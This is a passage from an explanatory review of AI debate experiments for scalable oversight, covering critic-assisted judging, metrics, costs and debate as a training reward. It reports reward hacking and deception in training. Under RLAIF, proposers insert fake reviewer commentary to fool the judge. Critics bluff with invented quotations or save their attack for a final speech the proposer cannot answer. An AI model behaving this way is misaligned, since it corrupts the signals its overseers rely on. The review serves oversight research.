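MCC gives all four of these judges sensible scores, but it depends on how many answers are correct. Take a judge who approves 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, the MCC is 0.80, and if 95% are correct, it is about 0.50. MCC can therefore fall during training just because the model gets more answers right. Reporting separate error rates for correct and wrong answers avoids this problem and shows which mistakes the judge makes. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed work is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds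 a reward.

In training experiments, the more important figure is how often the trained model is right. Researchers often report this as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The share of the gap that debate recovers depends heavily on the floor. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the peak accuracy of ordinary RLAIF (72.63%) as the floor and the peak accuracy of training on the known answers, or RLVR (77.30%), as the ceiling. Debate reached 74.74%, so it recovered 2.11 of 4.67 points, or 45%. Another natural floor is the weak judge's accuracy when it solves the problems itself, which was 66.70%. With that floor, debate recovers 76% of the gap, but ordinary RLAIF already recovers 56%, so debate gets credit for progress that the simple baseline also made. With the RLAIF floor, the gap is only 4.67 points, so a one-point error in debate's accuracy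 would change the 45% by about 21 percentage points.

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure, because deference would beat any protocol on it as long as the model is usually truthful. They propose the agent score difference, which measures how much better a model does by telling the truth than by lying. Researchers run the protocol twice on each question, with the model arguing first for the true answer and then for the false one. If the judge ends up giving the true answer probability p₁ in the first run and the false answer probability p₂ in the second, the agent score difference is log p₁ − log p₂. For example, if the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. Under full deference both probabilities are 1, so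 the difference is 0.

The logarithm becomes infinite when a probability is 0, so Sudhir and colleagues used another scoring rule, equal to 2(p₁ − p₂). They tested 100 school maths problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge and averaged the results over several stronger models. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, which means that the judge assigned the true answer a probability about 70 percentage points higher than the false one. A judge working alone scored 1.24, or about 62 points. Consultancy in which the judge could ask questions scored at most 0.37, or 18 points. Debate therefore beat consultancy by a wide margin but beat the judge working alone by only about 8 points.

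To measure the agent score difference, researchers have to instruct a model to argue for a false answer, so the measurement's accuracy depends on how well the model imitates a real deceiver. An average can also hide the rare questions on which lying gets a very high score.

### The matched budget

To give both sides the same budget, researchers can match the number of model calls, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the money spent or the reviewer's time. Calls are easy to count, but a one-word verdict uses far less compute than a long critique. Matching tokens works well when the same model plays every part. If the critic is a large model and the judge a small one, only money puts both on the same scale. If the judge is a person, the total should also include that person's time.

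Counting only the judge's work can miss nearly all of the cost. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) used 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The debaters cost about $500 per question and the judge about $3. An ordinary debate needs only a handful of calls, but the debaters can still account for most of the cost.

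Arcadia Alignment also tested whether the extra text alone explained debate's gains. The team gave the model that wrote the solutions a thinking budget as large as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on programming problems and visual puzzles, but longer thinking did better on formal maths proofs. The main experiments used only 28 questions across the three domains, so this split may not hold more widely, but it does show that the result of this control can depend on the task.

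Elasky and colleagues instead added a second independent consultant. Two consultants gave no reliable improvement over one, so more advocacy doesn't explain debate's gains. But the extra compute could have gone to the judge. In the same study, using a stronger judge raised consultancy's score much more than debate's, and so did giving the original judge a simpler prompt. The baseline's prompts therefore need as much care as the protocol's.

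Computation also adds up over the course of training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that debate took more steps to reach its peak, partly because they had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and partly because only half of each batch trained the solutions. Comparing the two peaks leaves out this extra computation, while comparing the methods after a small fixed number of steps puts debate at a disadvantage because it starts slowly. The fairest comparison plots accuracy against total computation and runs long enough to show whether either method declines after its peak.

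### A checklist for claimed wins

1. Look for the score from direct judging. If it is missing, the protocol may have beaten only a consultant who misled the judge.
2. Find out who chose the consultant's answer. If the researchers assigned it at random, the result concerns how debate works and says little about which procedure to use.
3. Compare the final verdicts with the stronger model's own accuracy. If the model is more accurate alone, deference wins on that task.
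4. If the judge could not see the evidence, look for the judge's score with the evidence in view.
5. Check how hard the task was. A baseline above about 95% leaves almost no room for a difference, and unreliable labels can use up what is left.
6. Work out how often the judge approved answers under each procedure. If the rates differ a lot, don't rely on accuracy or macro-F1 alone, and look at the error rates for correct and wrong answers separately.
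7. Turn any PGR back into percentage points, and write down the floor and the ceiling.
8. Price both sides, including the debaters' work, and ask what the baseline could have done with the same money and the same attention to its prompts.
9. Count questions, not verdicts. Several answers to one hard question tend to fail together, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge that treating them as independent made their own statistics overconfident.
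10. Check whether the win concerns verdicts or a trained model.

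## Using debate to help a weaker model grade answers

The simplest way to use debate involves no training. Developers prompt existing models to argue about an answer, and a weaker model, the judge, reads the arguments and grades the answer. Debate did well in early experiments, which hid the evidence from the judge. Once researchers let the judge see everything, the results became much less consistent.

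### Hidden and visible evidence

Khan, Hughes and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argue for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters had three rounds and a combined limit of 900 words, and a tool marked every quotation that appeared in the story. Model judges picked the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after hearing one consultant argue for an assigned answer, and 48% with no help. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60% in the same three conditions. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

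These gains depended heavily on the quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the tool for verifying quotations, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out that in the same experiment, verified quotations helped the judge more on their own than with arguments added. A model judge that could read the original story was right 92.5% of the time.

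Kenton, Siegel and colleagues then tested nine tasks with 128 questions each, using about five million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models judged. On the three tasks with a hidden article, debate beat unaided judging for every judge except the weakest, but giving the judge the article worked better still. Five other text tasks, covering maths, logic and general knowledge, hid nothing. There the comparison with unaided judging depended on the judge:

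| Judge | Effect of debate compared with judging alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No reliable difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

The results for the middle two judges are the most informative, because these judges were weaker than the debaters but could probably follow the arguments. Debate helped them slightly or not at all.

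The same experiments also compared open consultancy with a debate in which one side chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. Judges accepted wrong answers much less often with an opponent present, but they also rejected more right ones. The judges' own reasoning errors may explain why debate did not do better. In transcripts of 12 logic questions that the strongest judge got wrong after a debate, the judge's faulty logic caused 11 of the errors. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's case, but the judge failed to use it.

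A small replication with 100 school maths questions, four judges and seven debaters had similar results. Debate beat consultancy only slightly and did not consistently beat the judge working alone. Unlike in the story experiment, more persuasive debaters did not make the judge more accurate. Tests with newer models have not settled the question either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance.

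### A critic who may agree

The strongest results with visible evidence come from Elasky and colleagues, who used a proposer-critic debate:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic studies it and says whether it agrees or disagrees, with reasons.
3. Both write speeches over two rounds. They write at the same time, so each sees only what the other wrote in earlier rounds.
4. The judge reads the task, the solution and the speeches, and decides whether the solution is correct.

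The main baseline was open consultancy. In two shorter versions without the speeches, the judge saw either the solution alone (direct judging) or the solution and the critic's opening statement. The team used the same solutions across formats where possible, so that differences in scores would come from what the judge read.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Each of the five pairings had a stronger debater, which played both proposer and critic, and a weaker judge from the same developer. The number before the B in Qwen and gpt-oss names is the model's size in billions of parameters. The scores are macro-F1, and the changes are calculated from unrounded figures.

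| Task | Debater, judge | Tasks each solves alone | Open consultancy | Debate | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 0.766 | 0.906 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 0.615 | 0.773 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
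| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped on three pairings. On the other two, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, but it would have detected a gain of fourteen points.

Debate's gain on the larger Qwen pairing also depended on how strong the consultancy baseline was. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and trace the program itself, which sometimes led it to invent bugs in correct programs. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and debate's lead fell to 7.3 points. With the original prompt and the 122B model as judge, the lead was 3.3 points. With both changes it was 1.9 points, which could be chance. Debate scored between 0.833 and 0.847 in all four set-ups, while consultancy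 rose from 0.692 to 0.820. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format.

Judges approved fewer wrong answers after debate than after consultancy. Wrong approvals fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts with the larger Qwen pairing, from 18.3% to 8.3% with Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus, while wrong rejections barely changed. Compared with direct judging, in which the judge sees no arguments, debate reduced the Opus judge's wrong rejections from 21.0% to 0.8% of verdicts but raised its wrong approvals slightly, from 16.0% to 18.5%.

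### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

A critic needs to be better than the judge who would otherwise decide alone. Being better at checking solutions than at finding them is not enough, since this was true of the debater in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed.

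The table below compares the two. The critic's own score is calculated from the paper's counts of the critic's right and wrong opinions. The last two columns show how often the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the code or constructing a test, when it reached the right verdict.

| Pairing | Judge alone | Critic alone | Judge with one critique | Judge checks, answer only | Judge checks, with critique |
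|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 78% | 100% |
| Opus | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 61% | 25% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was 12 to 20 points better than the judge, and the judge improved to about the critic's level. The gpt-oss critic was worse than its judge and the smaller Qwen critic was about equal, so neither could help its judge much. Those two judges also checked far less after the critic spoke. With full speeches, checking fell just as much for gpt-oss, from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, but only from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B.

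Two programming problems show the difference between checking and summarising. In one, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total, but it accepted totals too small for any such tree. The larger Qwen judge, working alone, reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic pointed out that a tree with n nodes needs a total of at least 2n − 1, the judge worked out the limit itself and built its own test, with three nodes and a total of 3, which the program wrongly accepted.

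In the other problem, a gpt-oss program gave a wrong answer when the input was 0, and the critic named that input. The judge then wrote a table of checks that included a special case for 0 that the program did not contain, and approved the program with 99% confidence. The same could happen with the billing program, where a critic may name 29 February but the judge still has to work out what the code does with that date.

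The evidence for the judge's role is weaker than the evidence for the critic's. Both unsuccessful pairings lacked both a good critic and a judge who checks, so the experiment can't show what happens when a good critic is paired with a judge who doesn't check. Also, a single AI reviewer, Claude Opus, decided which verdicts counted as checked, and no person tested its reliability. The gap between 67% and 16% is probably too large to be explained by reviewer error, but the exact rates may be wrong.

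A later analysis casts more doubt on how much the judges really checked. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an updated post, reports the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classifies correctly, separately for cases where the critic was right and where it was wrong. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. This was the biggest drop of the three pairings reported, although the same judge had seemed to check nearly everything. Some drop is expected, because the questions that defeat a critic are usually hard for the judge too. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, despite instructions to verify for themselves.

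### One critique is enough

If the judge mostly adopts the critic's opinion, speeches after the critic's should change little. Elasky and colleagues found this on the three successful pairings, where the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time, and the scores did not differ reliably. The proposer's rebuttals rarely got a solution approved that the judge would otherwise have rejected, whether the solution was good or bad. The later speeches did sway the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, changing 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 the other way, with no overall improvement.

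Earlier work by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. But all of these results come from prompted models giving a single verdict. When Arcadia Alignment instead selected the solutions that scored best with the judge, a rebuttal round improved the selected solutions on programming and visual puzzles but made them worse on formal maths proofs. These experiments also provide little evidence about the theorems on long debates, in which each round narrows the dispute to a smaller claim. In the experiments, the judge could already see the whole solution, and the later rounds mostly continued an argument about it.

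Leaving out the speeches saves most of the cost of a debate. On the Gemini puzzles, not counting the cost of producing the solution, a critique and a verdict cost about $0.13 per puzzle, compared with $0.49 for a full debate, $0.22 for consultancy and $0.06 for a verdict alone. Verdicts were also more accurate with one critique than when the proposer defended itself.

### Could the money have bought something simpler?

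To control for extra computation, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, but only on the two Qwen code pairings. Debate had helped on only one of these. On that pairing, two consultants scored 0.717 and one scored 0.695, a difference that could be due to chance. On the other, smaller pairing, two consultants did worse than one, scoring 0.638 against 0.694.

The control did not compare two consultants directly with debate, but debate scored 0.833 on nearly the same problems, so a second consultant almost certainly would not have matched the critic on the larger Qwen pairing. However, each consultant wrote and defended its own program, so the extra computation produced a second program to grade rather than a closer look at the first. The team left the puzzles, where two of the three successes occurred, for later work. The control therefore shows that a second advocate is a poor substitute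 for a critic on one pairing, but it leaves open whether several independent verdicts from the judge would do as well as a critic.

A more competitive baseline is to let the stronger model grade the solution itself. When the 122B Qwen model acted as judge and saw only the solution, it scored 0.801, compared with 0.661 for the 35B judge. As a critic, with a different prompt, the same model scored about 0.86, slightly above the 0.846 that the weaker judge reached after reading its critique. On the Gemini and Opus pairings, the critic alone was within about three points of the full debate. A developer who trusted the stronger model could have used its verdict without the weaker judge, with little or no loss in score.

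A developer might keep the weaker judge because they may not trust the stronger model, which could share the proposer's mistakes or favour its work. The judge then has to catch the critic's errors, but the low recall when the critic was wrong suggests it often would not. The judge and critic also always came from the same model family, so they may have tended to miss the same errors. When a commenter raised this, the team thought it likely and planned to test critics from other families.

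### Competition maths

The June 2026 update to Elasky and colleagues' post added about 740 competition maths questions and three of the model pairings. The team counted two of them as successes, which brought the total to five of eight. Their comparison was with consultancy, and direct judging again changes the picture:

| Pairing | Answer only | Open consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
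| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Consultancy made every judge worse than seeing the answer alone, because the proposer persuaded the judge to approve wrong answers. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points but only matched showing the judge the answer alone. For the smaller Qwen pairing, full debate was five points worse than the answer alone. Only the larger Qwen pairing clearly gained from a critic, by about five points with a full debate and seven with a single critique. A critic improved on the simplest baseline in four of the eight pairings.

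### Is this still debate?

The debate researcher Julian Michael objected in the comments that a critic who is free to agree is not an adversary, and called the procedure "a scaffolded grader". Michael argued that research on scalable oversight needs to test opponents who are trying to win.

The team agreed that the procedure was not adversarial. They chose it because forcing a critic to attack correct solutions would make the comparison with open consultancy unnatural. They also described a training scheme in which the proposer and critic would compete for reward when they disagreed, earn nothing when they agreed on a correct solution, and both lose when they agreed on a wrong one. They plan to test this scheme and a zero-sum one, but no model earned any reward in these experiments.

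Michael's description fits the results, since most of the benefit came from a second model's opinion of the answer. This isn't a problem for a developer who wants more accurate labels, but it limits what we can conclude from the results about debate theory, which relies on an opponent with a reason to attack every false claim. A critic who always objects also makes the judge's job harder, because the judge must separate real objections from invented ones. In these experiments, the critics invented flaws in under 2% of puzzle cases and 3% to 11% of code cases.

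Michael also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, because consultancy makes judges approve more often. The team calculated that, for the larger Qwen pairing on code, two judges guessing at random with the real judges' approval rates would differ by only about one point in macro-F1, compared with the observed 14. They also reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers approved and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a judge who guesses scores 50% at any approval rate. On this measure, debate led consultancy by 13 to 14.3 points on the three original successes and by about six points on the two in maths, so the choice of metric does not explain the gains.

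### An audit to run first

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample before using debate to assign rewards. Their results suggest the following order:

1. Collect answers from the real task whose correctness is already known. Include plenty of wrong ones. In a sample of 200 programs of which 20% are faulty, only 40 test whether the judge catches bugs, and the measured catch rate could be off by 15 percentage points.
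2. Have the judge grade each answer alone, and try more than one prompt. A weak prompt here will make any critic look useful.
3. Have the critic grade the same answers separately. Compare how often each approves wrong answers and rejects correct ones. If the critic is no better than the judge, stop.
4. Show the judge one critique per answer and grade the sample again. If the score only reaches the critic's own, the critic's verdict alone would be cheaper, unless there is a reason not to trust it.
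5. Read the judge's reasoning, starting with the cases where the critic was wrong. Look for a test that the judge actually worked through, and check that it matches the code. If there are too few such cases, write some false criticisms of correct answers and see whether the judge accepts them.

For the billing program, the company could use old programs whose faults were found after release and programs that have run for years without trouble. The critic should find a good share of the old faults that the judge misses. The judge should also be able to reject a made-up complaint about a date that the code handles correctly.

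## Training a model with debate as its reward

The audit tests the judge on answers from models that aren't rewarded for misleading it. In training, the judge's verdict is the reward, which pushes the model towards whatever the judge approves. A judge that passes the audit at the start of a run may be nearly useless by the end. A critic could slow that decline by exposing errors as the model learns to hide them, but it could also make the decline worse, because the critic is learning to persuade the judge too.

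### One training step

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept frozen, meaning that it learned nothing during the run. The trained model began slightly below the judge at solving these problems and soon overtook it. One model played both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. For a single problem, a step goes like this:

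1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The share of votes for the solution is r.
4. The proposer earns r and the critic earns 1 − r. Both lose reward for breaking the format rules, and the critic loses some for exceeding its word limit.
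5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the responses that earned more become more likely.

The algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt, so on about half the problems the model writes several solutions, with one critique each. On the other half, it writes one solution and several critiques of it.

The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, which has no critic, so the judge votes on the solution alone. This takes much less computation than debate. If "several" means ten, training the proposer on ten solutions takes ten model responses and 80 verdicts with RLAIF, compared with 31 responses and 160 verdicts with debate, counting the half of the batch that trains the critic.

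### Earlier trained debaters

Before 2026, the main evidence for debate training came from Arnesen and colleagues. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories the judge could not read. The reward was the judge's confidence in the debater's side, so training did not use the correct answers. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this training. Training a consultant the same way brought no such gain.

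After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. Debaters' success at persuading the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their success at persuading GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned tricks that worked only on the training judge.

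However, judges were just as accurate when each side gave one speech, with no chance to reply, as when each side gave two, so refutation seems to have added little. Arnesen and colleagues also measured the judge's accuracy in debates where, by design, half of all speeches defended a wrong answer. Their results therefore don't show whether debate training improves the answers a model gives when it can choose them, which is what a developer would want.

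### The result on maths problems

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with RLAIF and RLVR as ways to train a model. The table shows the share of new problems that each trained model solved at its best point in training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.63% | 3 |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.74% | 4 |
| Known answers (RLVR) | 77.30% | 1 |

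Debate's PGR is 45% with the RLAIF peak as the floor. However, the RLVR ceiling comes from a single run. If the ceiling were at the lower end of its 95% interval (75.85%), the same two-point gain would give a PGR of 66%.

A two-point gain would hardly justify the extra work. But comparing peaks gives RLAIF an advantage it would not have in practice, because the team used the known answers to find them. Developers who had known answers for every problem would train on those and skip the judge. Without those answers, they would see only the reward, which kept rising under RLAIF after accuracy had started to fall, so they would have no reason to stop training.

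Under debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through the run, so a team that stopped late would have lost little. The judge's MCC, which measures how well its verdicts match the correct answers, fell steadily under RLAIF but stayed stable for much longer under debate. This stability matters more than the two-point difference, because a team using RLAIF has to guess when accuracy peaks and loses a lot if it stops too late.

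### What the models learned

Under RLAIF, the proposer learned to impersonate the judge by inserting commentary into its solutions as if the judge, or a critic, had already reviewed them. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The proposer also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. For the billing program, the equivalent would be ending the file with a comment that a reviewer has confirmed every date calculation.

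The proposer in the debate runs still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not learn to impersonate the judge. The critic learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which won some votes but rarely a majority.

In most runs, the prompt instructed the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because confirming a correct solution earned almost no reward. A prompt that asked for the strongest case against every solution led to the same behaviour.

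Training with this reward also overcame an instruction to give wrong answers. The proposer obeyed at first, then learned to ignore the prompt and reached about the same peak accuracy as without the instruction. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a goal acquired in training may be much harder to remove than an instruction in the prompt.

Judge hacking also spreads easily from one problem to another. When the team trained on a fifth of the data, the RLVR model did much worse on new problems than on its training problems, but the RLAIF model's reward carried over much better. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a flaw in the judge is the same on every problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a few hackable training problems could teach a model to mislead the judge on every problem.

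The team does not fully understand why debate protected the judge. One possibility is that a critic can tell the judge that the proposer wrote the praise at the end of a solution, so adding praise no longer earns reward.

### Conditions for success

Debate training worked only when critiques were limited in length. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think that the critic will learn to hack the judge by default in debate training unless developers restrict the players. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked and gave similar peak accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate.

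A word limit can also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error. In the billing program, 150 words are enough to name 29 February and the line that mishandles it, but may be too few to explain how two functions, each correct on its own, combine to charge a customer twice.

The debate model also trained slowly, with a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch for the proposer. The proposer and critic shared one set of weights, so learning to criticise may have interfered with learning to solve problems. Separate models would avoid this but need twice the memory.

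The lower learning rate could explain some of debate's stability. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seed, so none of them used the lower rate. A model that changes more slowly should take longer to learn to hack the judge. RLAIF reached a 90% impersonation rate 30% of the way through its run. If hacking took four times as long, RLAIF would not reach that rate before the run ended. The lower rate probably doesn't explain all of debate's advantage, because debate also reached a higher peak. But an RLAIF run at the lower rate would show how much of the stability came from the critic.

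### Weaker judges

The runs with a weaker judge offer cleaner evidence because they compare two forms of debate. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. They compared RLAIF, debate with one critique, and debate in which the proposer could also rebut the critique.

With RLAIF, the proposer very quickly learned to exploit the weakened judge. Adding a critique made both the judge's verdicts and the proposer's answers more accurate, and adding a rebuttal to the critique improved both further. With the rebuttal, training against the weakened judge produced a model nearly as accurate as training against the normal judge with a single critique. Rebuttals did not help the normal judge in preliminary runs, perhaps because its verdicts were already stable.

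Training improved the solutions, but neither player argued honestly in the transcripts. When the protocol allowed only a single critique, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely saying that the proposer had misread the problem. When it also allowed a rebuttal, the proposer answered in bold text and capitals and accused the critic of misconduct.

### Simpler fixes that failed

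Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways of making RLAIF harder to hack without a critic:

- **Comparing pairs.** The judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one. The hope was that a correct solution would expose a wrong one beside it. The model hacked the judge faster than before, because the judge often chose on grounds other than correctness.
- **Numbered steps.** The proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, possibly because the format took effort away from the maths.

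These failures make the baseline look harder to improve on, which counts in debate's favour. But preliminary runs of two debate variants, one that allowed draws and one that used an existing model as a critic without training it, also did no better than RLAIF or did worse.

### A critic that fools the judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a debate-training experiment by Wells and colleagues. In the latter, the debaters were copies of a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion parameters, working on school competition problems, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer improved while the judge got worse. As in the DeepMind experiment, debate's results fell between those of a baseline without a critic and those of training on known answers.

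But the critic learned to attack everything. It used harsh, emotive language to call correct solutions incomplete or insufficient, and the judge increasingly rejected them. In the version with a rebuttal, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first, then criticize it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposer could still improve because training depends on the differences between rewards. Suppose the judge at first approves 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, but only 20% and 5% after the critic learns to attack everything. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones, so the proposer still learns to prefer them. A proposer that fools the judge does more damage than such a critic because it raises the reward for wrong solutions. This is a possible explanation for the pattern,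 but nobody has tested it directly. It also suggests that debate can train a good proposer while leaving the developer with an unreliable judge.

The evidence is preliminary. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline's. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, so the team limited each response to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues consider an artificial way of weakening it. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, there was no longer a clear difference between debate and the baseline.

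### Selecting answers as a substitute for training

A debate training run is expensive and hard to repeat, so Arcadia Alignment imitated one by selection. Suppose a model writes 50 solutions to a problem and the judge scores them all. Drawing ten at random and keeping the best of the ten favours high scores, as training does, but leaves the model unchanged. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance that best-of-n picks the one at rank k is:

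(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50 and n = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being picked, compared with 2% for a random choice. Raising n applies more pressure. If accuracy then falls, the judge's favourites are wrong more often than its other choices.

For debate, the same procedure applies first to critiques and then to solutions. Each solution gets 50 critiques, and selection favours those that lower the judge's score most. Selection among solutions then favours those that hold up best against these critiques. The strength of selection can therefore differ between the critic and the proposer, which is hard to arrange in real training.

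Without a critic, stronger selection made the programs worse while the judge's approval of them rose, but it raised accuracy on visual puzzles by about 20 points. An ordinary prompted critic prevented most of the decline on programs and also helped on formal proofs. Extra thinking tokens improved the proposer's solutions but did not stop strong selection from lowering accuracy on programs and puzzles.

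Across ten programming problems, strengthening the critic barely changed the average. It helped on five, where the critic could work out an input that broke the program, and hurt on at least one where even the best critique could not give such an input. The team did not rule out a small average gain, which ten problems were too few to detect.

Selection can reward a critique that reaches the right verdict through wrong arithmetic. In one example, a program used the formula NM(NM + N − 1) for the average number of steps that a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. A weak critique tried two arms of length one, calculated 6 steps, and found that the formula agreed. It then insisted, without evidence, that the formula must fail somewhere else, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique calculated 4 steps for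 the same network, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct figure is 5, so the program was wrong, but the stronger critique had also miscalculated.

### Does the critic need training?

Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential, because runs with an untrained critic did no better than RLAIF. But Arcadia Alignment found that an untrained critic provided nearly all the benefit. The two results may be compatible, and there are a few possible explanations, but no one has tested them.

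The most plausible explanation is that selection optimizes too weakly. Best-of-ten can make a solution at most ten times as likely. If one solution in a million impersonates the judge, selection can raise that to at most one in 100,000, whereas after RLAIF training almost every solution did so. An untrained critic may handle ordinary mistakes well but fail against tricks that appear only after thousands of training steps. Arcadia Alignment raises a similar possibility, that training the critic might help only once the proposer has started to exploit the untrained critic.

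The critics may also have differed in ability. Arcadia Alignment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both proposer and critic, so the two were evenly matched. Kenton and colleagues give few details about their critics, which were untrained. An untrained critic that starts out as capable as the proposer will fall behind as the proposer improves.

Some of the apparent benefit of an opponent may come from averaging. In a follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment results, a researcher compared averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques with picking the most damaging critique from the same samples. Averaging gave a large gain, while picking the most damaging critique added very little except on programs with a rebuttal round. If that holds in training, a developer could generate several critiques of each solution instead of training the critic.

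Settling this would require training the same proposer separately against an untrained critic, several averaged critiques, and a critic that learns alongside it.

### Do rebuttals help?

Whether rebuttals help depends on the judge and the task. In the DeepMind experiment, they helped the weakened judge but not the normal one. In the selection experiments, they helped on programs and puzzles but made results worse on formal proofs. Rebuttals may have helped in those experiments because the judge answered with a single word and no reasoning, which made it similar to DeepMind's weakened judge. However, when Arcadia Alignment let one judge reason before deciding on the programs, the pattern across debate formats barely changed.

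On formal proofs, rebuttals raised the judge's approval while accuracy fell, so they probably persuaded the judge to accept bad proofs. A proof often depends on whether a particular lemma exists in a software library. If a proposer insists that it does, a judge that can't look it up has little basis for deciding whether that's true. With the billing program, the reviewer can run the code with the disputed date and check the result, which makes a false rebuttal much riskier for the proposer.

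Who speaks last may matter as much as the number of speeches. Wells and colleagues let the critic speak last, and it learned to save its attack for its final speech. In the DeepMind runs with a rebuttal, the proposer spoke last, so the critic couldn't hold its attack until the end. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show which order works better, but a direct test would be simple to set up.

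### Protecting the judge or improving its checking

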